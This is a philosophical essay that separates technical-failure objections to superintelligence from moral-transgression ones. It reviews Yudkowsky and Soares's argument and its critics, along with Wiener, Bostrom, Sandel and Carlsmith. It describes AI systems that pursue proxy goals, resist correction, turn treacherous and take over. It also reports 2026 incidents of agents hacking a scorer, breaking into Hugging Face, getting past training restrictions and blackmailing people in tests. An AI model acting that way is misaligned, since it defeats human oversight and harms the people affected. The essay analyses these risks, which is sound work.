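# Technical Failure and Moral Transgression as Grounds for Opposing Superintelligence

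## Two kinds of objection and a test that separates them

People might oppose building a bridge because they think it will collapse, or because they think no bridge should stand there, for example because the far bank is a burial ground. Thicker steel might resolve the first objection but not the second, which doesn't depend on how strong the bridge is.

People who oppose building superintelligence give both technical and moral reasons, often together. Superintelligence means an AI system that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building one in the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call for a prohibition. Whether anything could change an opponent's mind depends a good deal on which kind of reason they have.

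Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 of an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a stricter definition, under which a system counts only if adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its performance. It also allows that a machine that only matches human experts, but does so across a broad set of tasks, might arguably count as superintelligent. The exact threshold hardly matters for sorting objections, though it matters a lot to anyone who has to write a law.

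Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. This definition does not require the goals to be good, although the word has moral connotations. If the makers intend something vile and the system pursues it, the system is aligned.

The failure objection holds that superintelligence should not be built because it will not do what its makers intend and they could not correct it in time. Engineers can switch off many misbehaving machines, find the fault and try again, so the case against superintelligence needs the further claim that there would be no second try. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes perhaps the bluntest version, from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which says that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", on anything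 like today's understanding, would lead to human extinction. This claim is limited to current techniques, and the word "premature" in the proposed agreement's title also suggests an objection to building superintelligence too soon, rather than at any date. The objection does not require certainty either. According to the same proposal, many experts put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction at around 10%, which many people would consider high enough to oppose building it.

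The transgression objection is that people should not build superintelligence, even if it works, because building it oversteps a moral or natural limit. *'Playing God' and 'Vexing Nature'* (Kirkham, 2006), a philosophical paper about objections to genetic engineering, distinguishes three reasons people give for forbidding some manipulation of nature: a belief in boundaries that humans should not cross whatever the consequences, bad effects on humans, and bad effects on other beings. Only the first is a transgression objection, because the other two depend on outcomes.

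### The success test

Most objections can be sorted by asking whether they would still stand if everyone knew in advance that the machine would work as intended.

In two invented letters to a newspaper, an engineer and a teacher oppose building a superintelligent machine. The engineer writes, "We have no way to check what such a machine is really after, and by the time we found out, it would be too late to switch it off." The teacher writes, "We have no right to make a mind above our own, even a well-behaved one." If we could be sure the machine would behave well, the engineer would have no objection left and might well support building it, but the teacher's objection would still stand.

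(The supposition has to be that people *know*. If the machine merely happened to work, the engineer could still complain that its makers had gambled with everybody's life and got lucky, and she would have a point. That complaint has a moral rule in it, a rule against reckless gambles. But where people know the outcome there is no gamble, so it goes with the failure objection.)

People have made the same move in arguments about genetic engineering. Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, starts with cloning, which most scientists then thought unsafe, and asks whether it would still be objectionable if clones ran no greater risk than other children. He then supposes away other problems. Gene therapy for muscles might be unfair to other athletes, but some athletes have always had better genes than others. Making children taller might start an arms race in height, but a government could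 subsidise the treatment for the poor and tax the buyers to compensate everyone who ends up relatively shorter. Choosing a child's sex by discarding embryos troubles people who think an embryo is a person, but a clinic in Virginia could sort sperm before conception, and offered this only to couples who wanted to balance sons and daughters.

Sandel is still uneasy after setting aside concerns about safety, fairness, embryos and sex discrimination. He objects to a "drive to mastery", which he thinks blinds people to the fact that human talents are partly a gift. He could be wrong about that, but his objection doesn't rely on a hidden claim about risk. In his book *The Case Against Perfection*, he says explicitly that his reasons "go beyond safety and fairness".

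The test's most awkward limit is that an objection can pass it without being about a moral boundary. Somebody might object that superintelligence would work exactly as intended and put nearly everyone out of a job. This objection applies even if the technology succeeds. But it is a transgression objection only if the objector believes that no amount of good could make up for the lost jobs, because there are things one may not do to people whatever they get in exchange. Otherwise, unemployment is one harm to weigh against the benefits.

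"As intended" also doesn't specify whose intentions count. A company's board might want to run the country and have a machine that does exactly what the board wants. If the makers' intentions count, the machine works and the citizens' objection survives. But the machine has failed if the citizens' intentions count, so supposing that it works as intended removes their objection. Alignment is conventionally defined by the makers' intentions, and it is simplest to keep that definition, but anyone who tries the test on a real opponent should say whose intentions they mean.

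People tend to hold several reasons at once. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, writes that critics of genetically modified organisms often word their objections as worries about risk, that moral views about nature are harder to express, and that some of the worries about risk may contain such views. One California official was unusually frank in saying that the GloFish, a genetically modified aquarium fish, was for him "a question of values, not a question of science". *Playing God and tampering with nature*, an online survey of 4,593 Australians about synthetic biology, found that people who spoke of "playing God" sometimes also gave meaningful information about the risks they saw. The wording of an objection therefore may not show whether evidence of safety would satisfy the person making it.

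Asking people to suppose that superintelligence would work is an easy way to find out which kind of objection they have, provided they accept the supposition. Some instead reply, "But you could never know that it would work." This reply is sometimes an evasion, but taken literally it is a very strong form of the failure objection. It shows that a person can want a permanent ban without believing in any sacred limit.

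### The ground of a ban and its duration

Why someone wants a ban and how long they want it to last are separate questions. People can easily confuse them by assuming that anyone who wants a permanent ban has religious reasons and anyone who wants a temporary one has engineering reasons.

A conditional ban ends when stated conditions, called lifting conditions, are met. A permanent ban has no lifting conditions, though a later parliament could still repeal it, as it could any law. Either kind of ban can rest on either kind of objection.

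| | Conditional ban | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure objection** | "Do not build it until someone can show that it will do what its makers intend." | "Never build it: nobody could ever be sure beforehand, and one mistake would be the last." |
| **Transgression objection** | "Do not build it until the people who must live with it have agreed." | "Never build it: a mind above our own is not ours to make." |

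The demand for agreement may look out of place beside the word "transgression". But try the success test on it. Suppose everyone knew that the machine would work. People could still say that nobody had asked them, and that deciding the future of everyone without asking is wrong even when it goes well. The limit here is a moral one, and it happens to be a limit that consent can lift. (Someone who wants a vote only because voters might spot a danger is making a failure objection after all.)

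Real proposals combine these categories. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, given in full in *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition, one about safety and one about public support. MeriTalk reported that a United States Senate bill of September 2026 would permanently ban machines that humans cannot control and pause other advanced AI work until Congress sets safety rules. The ban is a "never" based on a worry about control, and the pause is a "not yet."

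### Weighing, side constraints and hubris

The lost jobs left a question open: would enough good make up for it? Consequentialists, who judge an act by the state of affairs it brings about, put that question to everything. Their reasoning about superintelligence fits on one line. Let *p* be the probability that the machine fails, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the net benefit if it works. Then build it only if

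(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*.

If *p* is 10%, the benefit *B* must exceed one ninth of the loss, which is hard to meet if the loss is that everyone would die. If *p* is 1%, *B* must exceed only one ninety-ninth of the loss. The success test amounts to setting *p* to zero, so any positive *B* is enough. If lost jobs are merely a harm to weigh against the benefits, they reduce *B*.

A side constraint, by contrast, is a moral rule that forbids an act whatever good the act would bring, so none of those three letters appears in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known form in 1974, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates it with an example. A murderer is about to kill three people, and the only way to stop him is to kill a fourth person, who is innocent. Someone who aimed to minimize killings would kill the fourth person,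 but on Nozick's view one may not. The rule against killing limits what each person may do in pursuit of any aim, including the aim of reducing the number of killings. His reason is that people lead separate lives. Society is not a larger being that gives up one part of itself for the good of the rest, so killing the fourth person would be using one person for the benefit of others.

Constraints need not be absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), on theories that hold some acts wrong however good their effects, describes a moderate version called threshold deontology, in which a constraint holds until the consequences of keeping it become dire enough. Perhaps one may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand, though nobody has a very good explanation for why the threshold should be a thousand rather than nine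 hundred. So the teacher could think it wrong in itself to make a greater mind and still allow it if nothing else would stop an asteroid. Hers would still be a transgression objection, with a very high threshold.

Applying Nozick's side constraints to superintelligence raises a more serious difficulty. The constraints protect somebody. The innocent fourth person, for example, has a complaint that is easy to state. If a superintelligence works as intended and harms no one, it is less clear whom its maker has wronged. The answer could be God, nature, humanity at large or the machine itself, but each needs its own defence. Without one, the teacher's objection has the form of a side constraint but lacks Nozick's reason for it.

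Kirkham suggests that many objections of this sort look like appeals to a rule but express doubt about the character and intentions of the person who acts. The traditional name for the suspected fault is hubris, but the word has two senses, as in "it is hubris to think we could control a superintelligence" and "it is hubris to make one".

A critic who calls the *belief* hubris is accusing someone of overconfidence. Kirkham describes this secular sense as mistaking a great deal of power, knowledge and foresight for omnipotence and omniscience. If the critic calls the *making* hubris, the charge is that someone claims a standing they do not have, which is closer to the Greek idea of people who do not know their proper place. Sandel means something like this when he finds hubris in parents who design their children. He objects to their wish to master "the mystery of birth", even if they have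 judged every risk correctly.

The success test separates the two senses. If everyone knows that the machine will work, confidence in it is warranted and the charge of overconfidence no longer applies. The charge about standing still applies, and success might even make it more serious. A speaker who switches between the senses can make a worry about engineering sound like a moral prohibition, or the reverse.

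Kirkham points out that an appeal to consequences gives the charge about standing some substance, but strips it of its "categorical mantle". If the charge rests on a warning that such projects always end badly, then evidence that this one will not is a fair reply.

### What would answer each objection

An engineer can tell from a failure objection what would answer it. The objection claims both that the machine will not do what its makers intend and that they could not correct it in time, so showing that either claim is false would be enough. Perhaps nobody knows how to show this, and there may be no trustworthy test for a machine that outthinks its testers. Still, the engineer who wrote to the newspaper has told her opponents what to work on, and if they succeed, she should change her mind.

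No laboratory result bears on the teacher's letter in that way. Someone might change her mind by showing that the limit she believes in does not exist, or that people cross it every day without complaint. If her limit were a matter of consent, a vote might settle it. But a company that replies with a better safety record does not address her objection. If she signs petitions about safety because those are the ones available, a solution to the safety problem would remove the petitions' stated reasons for a ban, though she would still want one.

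## The argument that superintelligence will fail technically

The engineer who wrote to the newspaper packed a long argument into a single sentence. Written out, it has four premises.

1. People find it hard to state a goal that stays good when a powerful machine pursues it.
2. Even when they state the goal well, training may give the machine a different one.
3. Nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to gain resources and to resist correction.
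4. Once the machine is powerful enough, the first serious error is fatal, so nobody gets to learn from it.

A machine could pursue the wrong thing either because its goal was badly stated or because it was badly trained, so solving only one of these problems does not refute the argument. Showing that such a machine would accept correction, or that people would survive its errors, would be enough to refute the argument.

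The argument can matter even to someone who doubts each of its steps. Someone might assign an 80% chance to each of three steps: the machine has a wrong goal, it then resists correction, and the resulting error is fatal. The chance of all three is then about 51%. A sceptic who assigns each step a 25% chance still gets about 1.6%. Adler, in a review with the same title as the book it discusses, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls even a 1–2% chance of everyone's death "an absolutely outlandish probability to tolerate" if people can do anything about it.

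*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known version of the argument. They consider it an "easy call" that superintelligence would kill everyone, much as anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. They don't forecast when superintelligence will arrive or exactly how it would kill everyone, which they consider "hard calls". The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepted that a superintelligence could probably kill us, but wished the book had spelled out and defended its other assumptions.

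### A goal that is hard to state

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He considered machines that act too fast for people to interrupt, and wrote that before starting one, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

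He gave the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory makes bottles until the unsold stock bankrupts him, and he learns only then that he should have stopped six months earlier.

Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose each bottle costs $1 to make and sells for $3, and customers buy at most 10,000 bottles a month. If the factory makes *q* bottles, the monthly profit in dollars is

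3 × min(*q*, 10,000) − *q*,

where min(*q*, 10,000) is the number of bottles sold. Up to 10,000 bottles, each extra one adds $2 to the profit, which peaks at $20,000. After that, each extra bottle loses $1. At 30,000 bottles the profit has gone.

The owner wants money, but he told the machine to make bottles because more bottles had always meant more money. The number of bottles is a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to measure than the real target. A weak machine that can raise output only to 9,000 bottles makes him richer, so he concludes that he chose a good instruction. A machine five times as capable, given the same instruction, loses him $15,000 a month. The goal was wrong from the start, but it lost him money only when the machine was strong, and no test on the weak machine would have revealed the error.

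Someone who told a machine to make bottles might add "but only as many as we can sell", and the machine might then sell them for a penny each. In *God and Golem, Inc*, his 1964 book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener observed that people usually get what they want by checking their progress against their hopes and turning back if necessary. Someone who hands the whole process to a machine has to foresee every step. Wiener said he would very much hate to ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle for taking over when he found himself driving at a tree.

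This premise would be false if we had a way to convey goals that stayed acceptable however hard a machine pursued them. Language models are arguably a step towards this. If an owner asked one to run the factory sensibly, it would probably work out that he didn't want more glass than he could sell. One alignment researcher, commenting on the post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the forum LessWrong, said that people in the field no longer really expect models to misunderstand their instructions in that way.

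It seems fair to ask anyone who still argues that machines will take instructions too literally to concede that a machine can work out what its owner meant. But it can still pursue something else, and what it pursues depends on how its makers trained it.

### A goal that training did not intend

Suppose the owner instead rewards the machine for profit itself. He trains it on ten years of records during which demand kept rising, so expanding the factory always increased profit. The machine might learn to pursue profit, or it might learn to pursue expansion. He could not tell which from its record, because both goals earned the same reward every time. The two goals diverge when demand falls and expansion no longer increases profit.

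Yudkowsky and Soares think modern AI is especially prone to this because engineers grow it rather than craft it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, describes the process. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a mathematical structure, then run an algorithm that adjusts them over trillions of words until the output improves. They can read every number in the result, but nobody can tell from 500 billion numbers what behaviour they produce.

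The book's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which explains why people like sugar and fat, but Adler doubts that anyone would have predicted that they would prefer the mixture frozen.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think this analogy fails. (They have a stake in the matter, since they were answering critics who say their own AI work will destroy the world.) Evolution can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts every number in the network directly, so it is more like a person learning than a species evolving. They therefore think that training does produce what it aims for. If a child grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, you can predict with some confidence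 that the child will think so too.

Training does seem to allow much finer control than evolution, but that doesn't settle what a system will do in conditions that training never covered. The training algorithm adjusts the system to raise its score, so if two goals earn the same score throughout training, the algorithm can't select for the one the developers intended. Developers could therefore be able to adjust every number in the system and still end up with one that pursues a different goal.

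Barnett and colleagues also dispute the evidence. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems that blackmailed people in test scenarios, cheated at coding tasks or flattered users into delusions, and they take these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behavior is typical of humans and rare in AI systems. The failure objection depends on whether the makers intended a drive, so it hardly matters whether the drive is alien or human. Rarity matters more, since millions of people use these systems every day without incident.

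Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same doubt could be raised about anyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it would be silly to suspect this without a specific reason.

The cookie example may not support the side that offered it. We trust the colleague because we have thousands of years of experience with people who could have poisoned one another and mostly didn't, but we have no experience with machines that could have taken over the world and didn't. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right to demand that the theory rule something out. If cruel behaviour confirms it and kind behaviour doesn't count against it, no observation could refute it.

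Either of two findings would, in principle, refute the premise. Researchers might learn to read a system's goals from its internal workings well enough to predict its behavior in situations unlike any it was trained on. Or they might show that trained systems keep the intended goal when circumstances change drastically, even when dropping it would be advantageous. Researchers have not yet done either for the largest models.

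### Reasons to gain resources and resist correction

A machine with the wrong goal would be only a minor problem if it let people change that goal. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the standard reasons for expecting that it would not. First, intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine could pursue a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Second, very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Whether a machine is making bottles or paperclips, more energy and raw material will help it, and being switched off will stop it, so it has a reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off.

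*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to one of the book's reviewers, argues that the machine would get rid of humanity as a side effect of pursuing its goal, without any malice, because humans compete with it for resources and might switch it off. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport reports that Yudkowsky compares this to people building a skyscraper on top of an ant heap even though they have nothing against the ants.

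None of this requires an AI to have feelings. Stockfish, a chess program, defends its queen because doing so helps it win, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it "wants" to win only in that sense.

Wiener raised a version of this worry in 1960 by comparing machines with slaves. He wrote that masters want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Many clever Greek slaves, he thought, must have ended up managing their Roman owners.

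The premise is easy to overstate. A machine can have a reason to do something and still not do it, and the strength of the reason depends on the machine's goal. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 10,000 bottles and then stop has little use for a sand mine. The argument applies best to goals that have no upper limit and reach far into the future. Companies could decline to build machines with such goals, but they face commercial pressure to build them, because an agent that pursues a long task without supervision is worth more than one that needs prompting.

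The argument that superintelligence will fail technically would be weaker if a highly capable system let its operators correct it, even when that meant giving up its goal, and kept doing so as its abilities grew. Barnett and colleagues think ordinary experience already provides some evidence against the argument, because people keep giving AI systems new tools and powers and rarely if ever catch them plotting.

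The usual reply is that a weak system has no reason to rebel, because it would lose. Bostrom called the moment when cooperation no longer serves the system's goals the "treacherous turn". Until then, a system that would rebel if it could looks exactly like an obedient one.

The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest here, because under this reply good behaviour doesn't count as evidence. The alignment researcher in the LessWrong debate made the point in what seems a better way. Systems that still make mistakes at everything else would have to make none at hiding their intentions, generation after generation, which the researcher thought very unlikely. If the tendency to act covertly exists, it should show up early and clumsily. Another participant agreed that clumsy systems would give themselves away, but said those were not the systems to worry about.

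### No second try

Engineers have made cars and aircraft safe by letting them fail, finding out why and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that superintelligence can't be made safe this way. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they divide history at the point where an AI becomes able to kill everyone. People can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it.

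They ask the reader to imagine considering a co-worker called Bob for dictator. The reader could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good conduct there is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

A theory can also pass many tests and still fail outside the range they covered. Newton's mechanics made very accurate predictions, but an engineer who used it to send a probe to another star at close to the speed of light would miss. The only advance warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

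Critics doubt that any such line exists. Barnett and colleagues point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through the same middle range, where people will observe problems and fix them, just as OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without a grand solution to alignment. Kraus also sees no reason to expect a clean break. He thinks the best ground for hope is that people could use each generation of AI to help align the next, but he concedes that today's chatbots are not very trustworthy assistants.

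The defenders reply that however small the steps, at some point a failure kills the people who could have learned from it, so whatever they learned earlier has to carry over. One participant in the LessWrong debate granted this but asked why those lessons shouldn't carry over, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

The premise shows that nobody will have tested the final step, but not that the step will go wrong. Anyone who concludes that it will must be relying on the earlier premises about goals. Still, without a test, people would be staking everything on a guess, perhaps a good one, and that may be enough for the engineer to oppose superintelligence.

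Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose a fight with a superintelligence, as a cavalry regiment of 1825 would lose to a modern army. Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power, that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would put real obstacles in a machine's way, and that simpler AI systems could monitor its memory and messages for signs of malice. Aaronson admits in his own review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that part of him still "screams out" that there must be practical bottlenecks Yudkowsky and Soares have missed. He nevertheless thinks that a reader who accepts a quarter of their book should want governments to be much more cautious.

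This premise would fail if people showed that they could contain or defeat a hostile superintelligence, or if alignment methods had a long record of working through large jumps in AI ability. One sceptic in the LessWrong debate set a more modest standard, wanting AI companies either to get failures on their current safety tests close to zero or to explain fully how GPT-2 Small, a tiny and very old language model, works. The sceptic admitted that even this would probably not change their overall view, though it would shift their expectations.

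Some people between these camps think alignment is hard in the way other large engineering projects have been. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, also on LessWrong, estimates that it will take more work than the steam engine did but probably less than the Apollo programme. The post says language models have made the problem easier and guesses that researchers are 10–20% of the way through, but at the present rate they would still not finish in time.

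### The incidents of 2026

Most of this debate took place before AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had done much damage. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their agents had acted beyond what people had authorised.

The largest case came in July, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

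This is good evidence that training can produce systems that pursue a high score by means nobody wanted. Wiener would have recognised the problem, and Barnett and colleagues listed "reward hacking", or getting a high score without doing the intended task, among the plausible risks.

The evidence for the premise about resources is weaker. The agents gained unauthorized access because it was useful for what they were doing, which is the pattern Bostrom described. But breaking in to learn about a scorer is much narrower than a general drive for power, and METR's finding about motive doesn't suggest that the agents were defending themselves against correction.

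OpenAI got a second try after its agents carried out an attack. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 and press reports, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and moved to contain them. Humanity survived and the company tightened its controls, as the critics of the fourth premise would expect. It is less reassuring that OpenAI traced the attack a week after it ended, because Wiener warned about this lag, in which people understand what a machine has done only after it has finished.

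One round of fixes did not end the problem. In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that another agent had got past restrictions during training. Someone who believes in learning from small failures can argue that the learning is still under way. But none of these agents was a superintelligence, so even a perfect record since July would not have tested what happens when a machine can defeat human attempts to control it.

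### What the argument's authors hope for

Yudkowsky and Soares indicate that they would not object to a superintelligence that everyone knew would work as intended. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that they would consider it "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". In a footnote in the book, which Adler quotes, they say that they would not wish a permanent stop on our species even if one were possible, and that they want life from Earth to go out and fill the stars. Adler also reports that they don't think alignment is impossible, but think it needs trial and error that superintelligence might not allow.

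The book's title leaves out their qualifier about present techniques and understanding, but they repeat it when asked. When the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he began his answer with the condition that people build it with anything like modern methods and anything like the current understanding.

In his earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that if someone could offer a powerful AI that did some vital piece of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, "I'll take it". He was accepting appalling odds to show how much worse he thinks the real ones are. But a person who thought such a machine was a sacrilege would reject it whatever the odds.

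Some of what they say does sound like "never". Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* calls for a moratorium that is "indefinite and worldwide", and an aside in the online supplement recommends that Earth "back off from the problem entirely". The aside comes with a reason, though. A regulator probably couldn't tell a sound theory of AI from one that merely looked sound, just as one could hardly have refused Newton's followers their starship over a wobble in Mercury's orbit. This is still a worry about failure, and "indefinite" means without a date, not without an end. (Others go further and claim to prove that nobody could ever control a superintelligence.)

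They do complain that nobody has asked ordinary people to consent to "this mad science experiment". By their account, people haven't consented to having their lives put at risk, so this complaint too would be much weaker if the risk were gone.

Bostrom gives the same answer less dramatically. Much of *Superintelligence* is about how to build a superintelligent machine safely, by limiting what it can do or by shaping its goals, and he recommends that people develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. This advice suggests that he does not consider building it forbidden.

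### The Frankenstein charge

Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, argues that the technical argument is the Frankenstein story in technical language. If he is right, the engineer and the teacher have the same objection, and the distinction between technical and moral objections does not hold.

A reviewer in the New Statesman (2025) similarly called Yudkowsky and Soares's book "science-fiction as much as it is polemic" and compared its superintelligence to Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's unknowable monster. Barnett and colleagues compare their work to theology, saying that the two build long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that don't exist, explain them in parables and end with a day of judgement.

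A story can give someone an idea without being the reason to believe it. We can test this by removing the story and seeing whether the conclusion loses any support. Wiener is a good test case because he used more fairy tales than anyone.

Wiener's favourite example was "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs. A soldier shows an old couple a dried paw that grants wishes. When he tries to burn it, the husband rescues it and wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, the couple learn that their son has died in an accident at the factory and that the company is offering them £200 in sympathy. They wish him back to life, hear something knocking at the door in the dark, and use the last wish to send it away. Wiener drew the moral that magic gives you what you asked for, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend".

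In Jacobs's story, the soldier explains that a holy man enchanted the paw to show that defying fate is foolish. This other moral would have suited the teacher well, since on this reading the couple's mistake was to wish at all. Wiener mentions the holy man's purpose but makes no use of it. He treats the couple's mistake as not specifying that they did not want the money if it meant their son's death.

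He also states his reason without appealing to magic. When two agents that are foreign to each other work together, and one has told the other only part of the purpose, the results will disappoint. If the process is also too quick to interrupt, they may be disastrous. The bottle factory illustrates this reasoning too, so the argument doesn't depend on the myth of the monkey's paw. If anything, the myth has become a misleading illustration, now that machines are quite good at guessing what people mean.

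The charge has more substance against the book. Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes, starts a plague and eventually takes over. They also present this as an illustration, saying that nobody can predict the actual path. But there is little direct evidence that a superintelligence would win, and a vivid story of a machine winning can persuade readers of more than the argument has shown. Kraus points out how much the story's setting helps Sable. Its makers do hardly any safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. If the case that a superintelligence would win depends on those details, then fiction has supplied part of a premise.

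Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* is a poor analogy for this argument. The creature suffers, and it turns on its maker because he abandoned it. A kinder Frankenstein might have had no trouble. People who build a skyscraper over an anthill have no grievance against the ants, and being kind to a machine would not help if its goal were wrong.

The golem might be a better match, but it doesn't support the charge. In the version that The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss* retells, a rabbi in Prague brings a clay figure to life with a slip of paper bearing God's name, and takes the paper out every Friday evening so that the golem can rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and the trouble starts. Making an artificial man had done no harm until then, so the story is a warning about poor maintenance.

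### Reckless builders and forbidden acts

The charge sounds plausible partly because failure arguments are full of moral language that engineers would rarely use about a weak bridge. Yudkowsky and Soares call the race to build superintelligence reckless and "legitimately insane". They describe risking everyone's life for a chance at one's own immortality as "mustache-twirling villainy".

But an act is reckless rather than forbidden if more care, knowledge or time would make it acceptable. A man who drives through a village at 100 miles an hour is doing something seriously wrong, but he could correct it by slowing down, and nobody concludes that driving itself is wrong. The teacher's charge is different because no amount of care would make the act acceptable.

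Wiener also made moral charges, in religious terms. He thought that using great powers for base purposes, such as private profit or nuclear war, was a modern sin of sorcery. His chief sinner was the "gadget worshiper", who admires machines because they never talk back and likes being able to blame them for his decisions. These charges fit well with Kirkham's suggestion that such objections express doubts about the character of the person who acts. Wiener objected to what people wanted the machines for, but he called the study of automata, including how to make them, a legitimate part of human curiosity, and he kept his distance from "the man who sees only blasphemy" in using machines to help with thought.

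The failure argument still presupposes an attitude to the world, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined in his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He takes the risk from AI seriously, but he asks what people have to believe about nature and power to find the argument natural. His answer is a thorough distrust, which he calls "deep atheism". On this view, nature doesn't care about us and intelligence as such won't either, so we can't expect anything good to happen unless somebody with good values is in control.

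Carlsmith worries about where this distrust stops. If a small error in a powerful machine's values would be catastrophic, then a small difference between two people's values should be catastrophic too if one of them became powerful enough. If your neighbour had unlimited power, you might lose nearly everything you care about. Followed to the end, the reasoning seems to imply that anyone who accepts it should try to take control before anyone else does, which is a conclusion many tyrants have also reached. Carlsmith wants to make room for gentler attitudes, including some respect for things that people did not make and do not control, and for the possibility that AI systems might deserve gentleness themselves. But he doesn't think being gentle keeps people safe. One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who loved the grizzly bears he lived among and was killed by one.

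Defenders can reply that people differ far less from each other than from machines, and that laws, rival powers and shared habits have kept human differences survivable. This is probably true of people today, but less obviously true of people with a superintelligence that does exactly what they tell it to.

Carlsmith's diagnosis also counts against Shermer's charge. People who object that science oversteps a natural limit usually think that nature, or whoever made it, has some authority or at least deserves the benefit of the doubt. Sandel objected to the drive to mastery, but Yudkowsky and Soares want people to master the mind so thoroughly that they can build a greater one on purpose. They object that the companies now trying to build one are far from that mastery.

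## The argument that building it oversteps a divine or natural limit

The teacher wrote in her letter that we have no right to make a mind above our own, and she would object however skilfully we made it. She gave no reason, but someone who agrees with her could argue as follows.

1. There is a limit to what people may make.
2. The limit comes from God, from nature or from the standing proper to human beings.
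3. Making a mind greater than ours crosses it.
4. Crossing it is wrong whatever good follows.

Almost everybody accepts some limit of this sort. Few people would defend breeding children for their organs, however many lives the organs saved. Anyone who applies such a limit to superintelligence has to explain, from whatever the limit is based on, why it covers machine minds and why good results could not excuse crossing it.

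### God, nature and human standing

A believer who says that God forbids superintelligence has to show that the prohibition exists and that people can know about it. Scripture gives less support for this than many assume. In Genesis, people build the tower of Babel to reach the heavens and make a name for themselves, and God confuses their language and scatters them. No law against the tower appears in the story, and readers have long disagreed about what the builders did wrong. In the Talmud, a sage called Rava makes a man and sends him to a colleague, who speaks to the man, gets no answer, and tells him to return to his dust. Nobody in the passage accuses Rava of a sin, and the passage begins with the claim that the righteous could create a world if they wished.

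Someone who appeals to a natural limit has to assume that nature contains purposes, or an order that deserves respect. The limit can't be a law of physics, because nobody needs a rule against breaking a law that can't be broken. The physician and bioethicist Leon Kass defends something like this view of nature. In an essay in Azure, he writes that biologists have the complete DNA sequences of several organisms, but cannot learn from them how the life of a buffalo differs from that of a butterfly, or use them to explain the "purposive efforts" each makes to keep itself whole.

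Most of the classic writing on natural limits is about genetic engineering and cloning, and its arguments fit those much better than they fit superintelligence. If Kass is right, an engineer who redesigns a buffalo may be thwarting its nature. But a superintelligence consists of chips and software, and its makers need not alter any living creature.

An essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* argues that human dignity implies a special moral status for human beings, and that this status ultimately requires belief in a soul. It adds that materialists who deny the soul usually find some way to bring it back.

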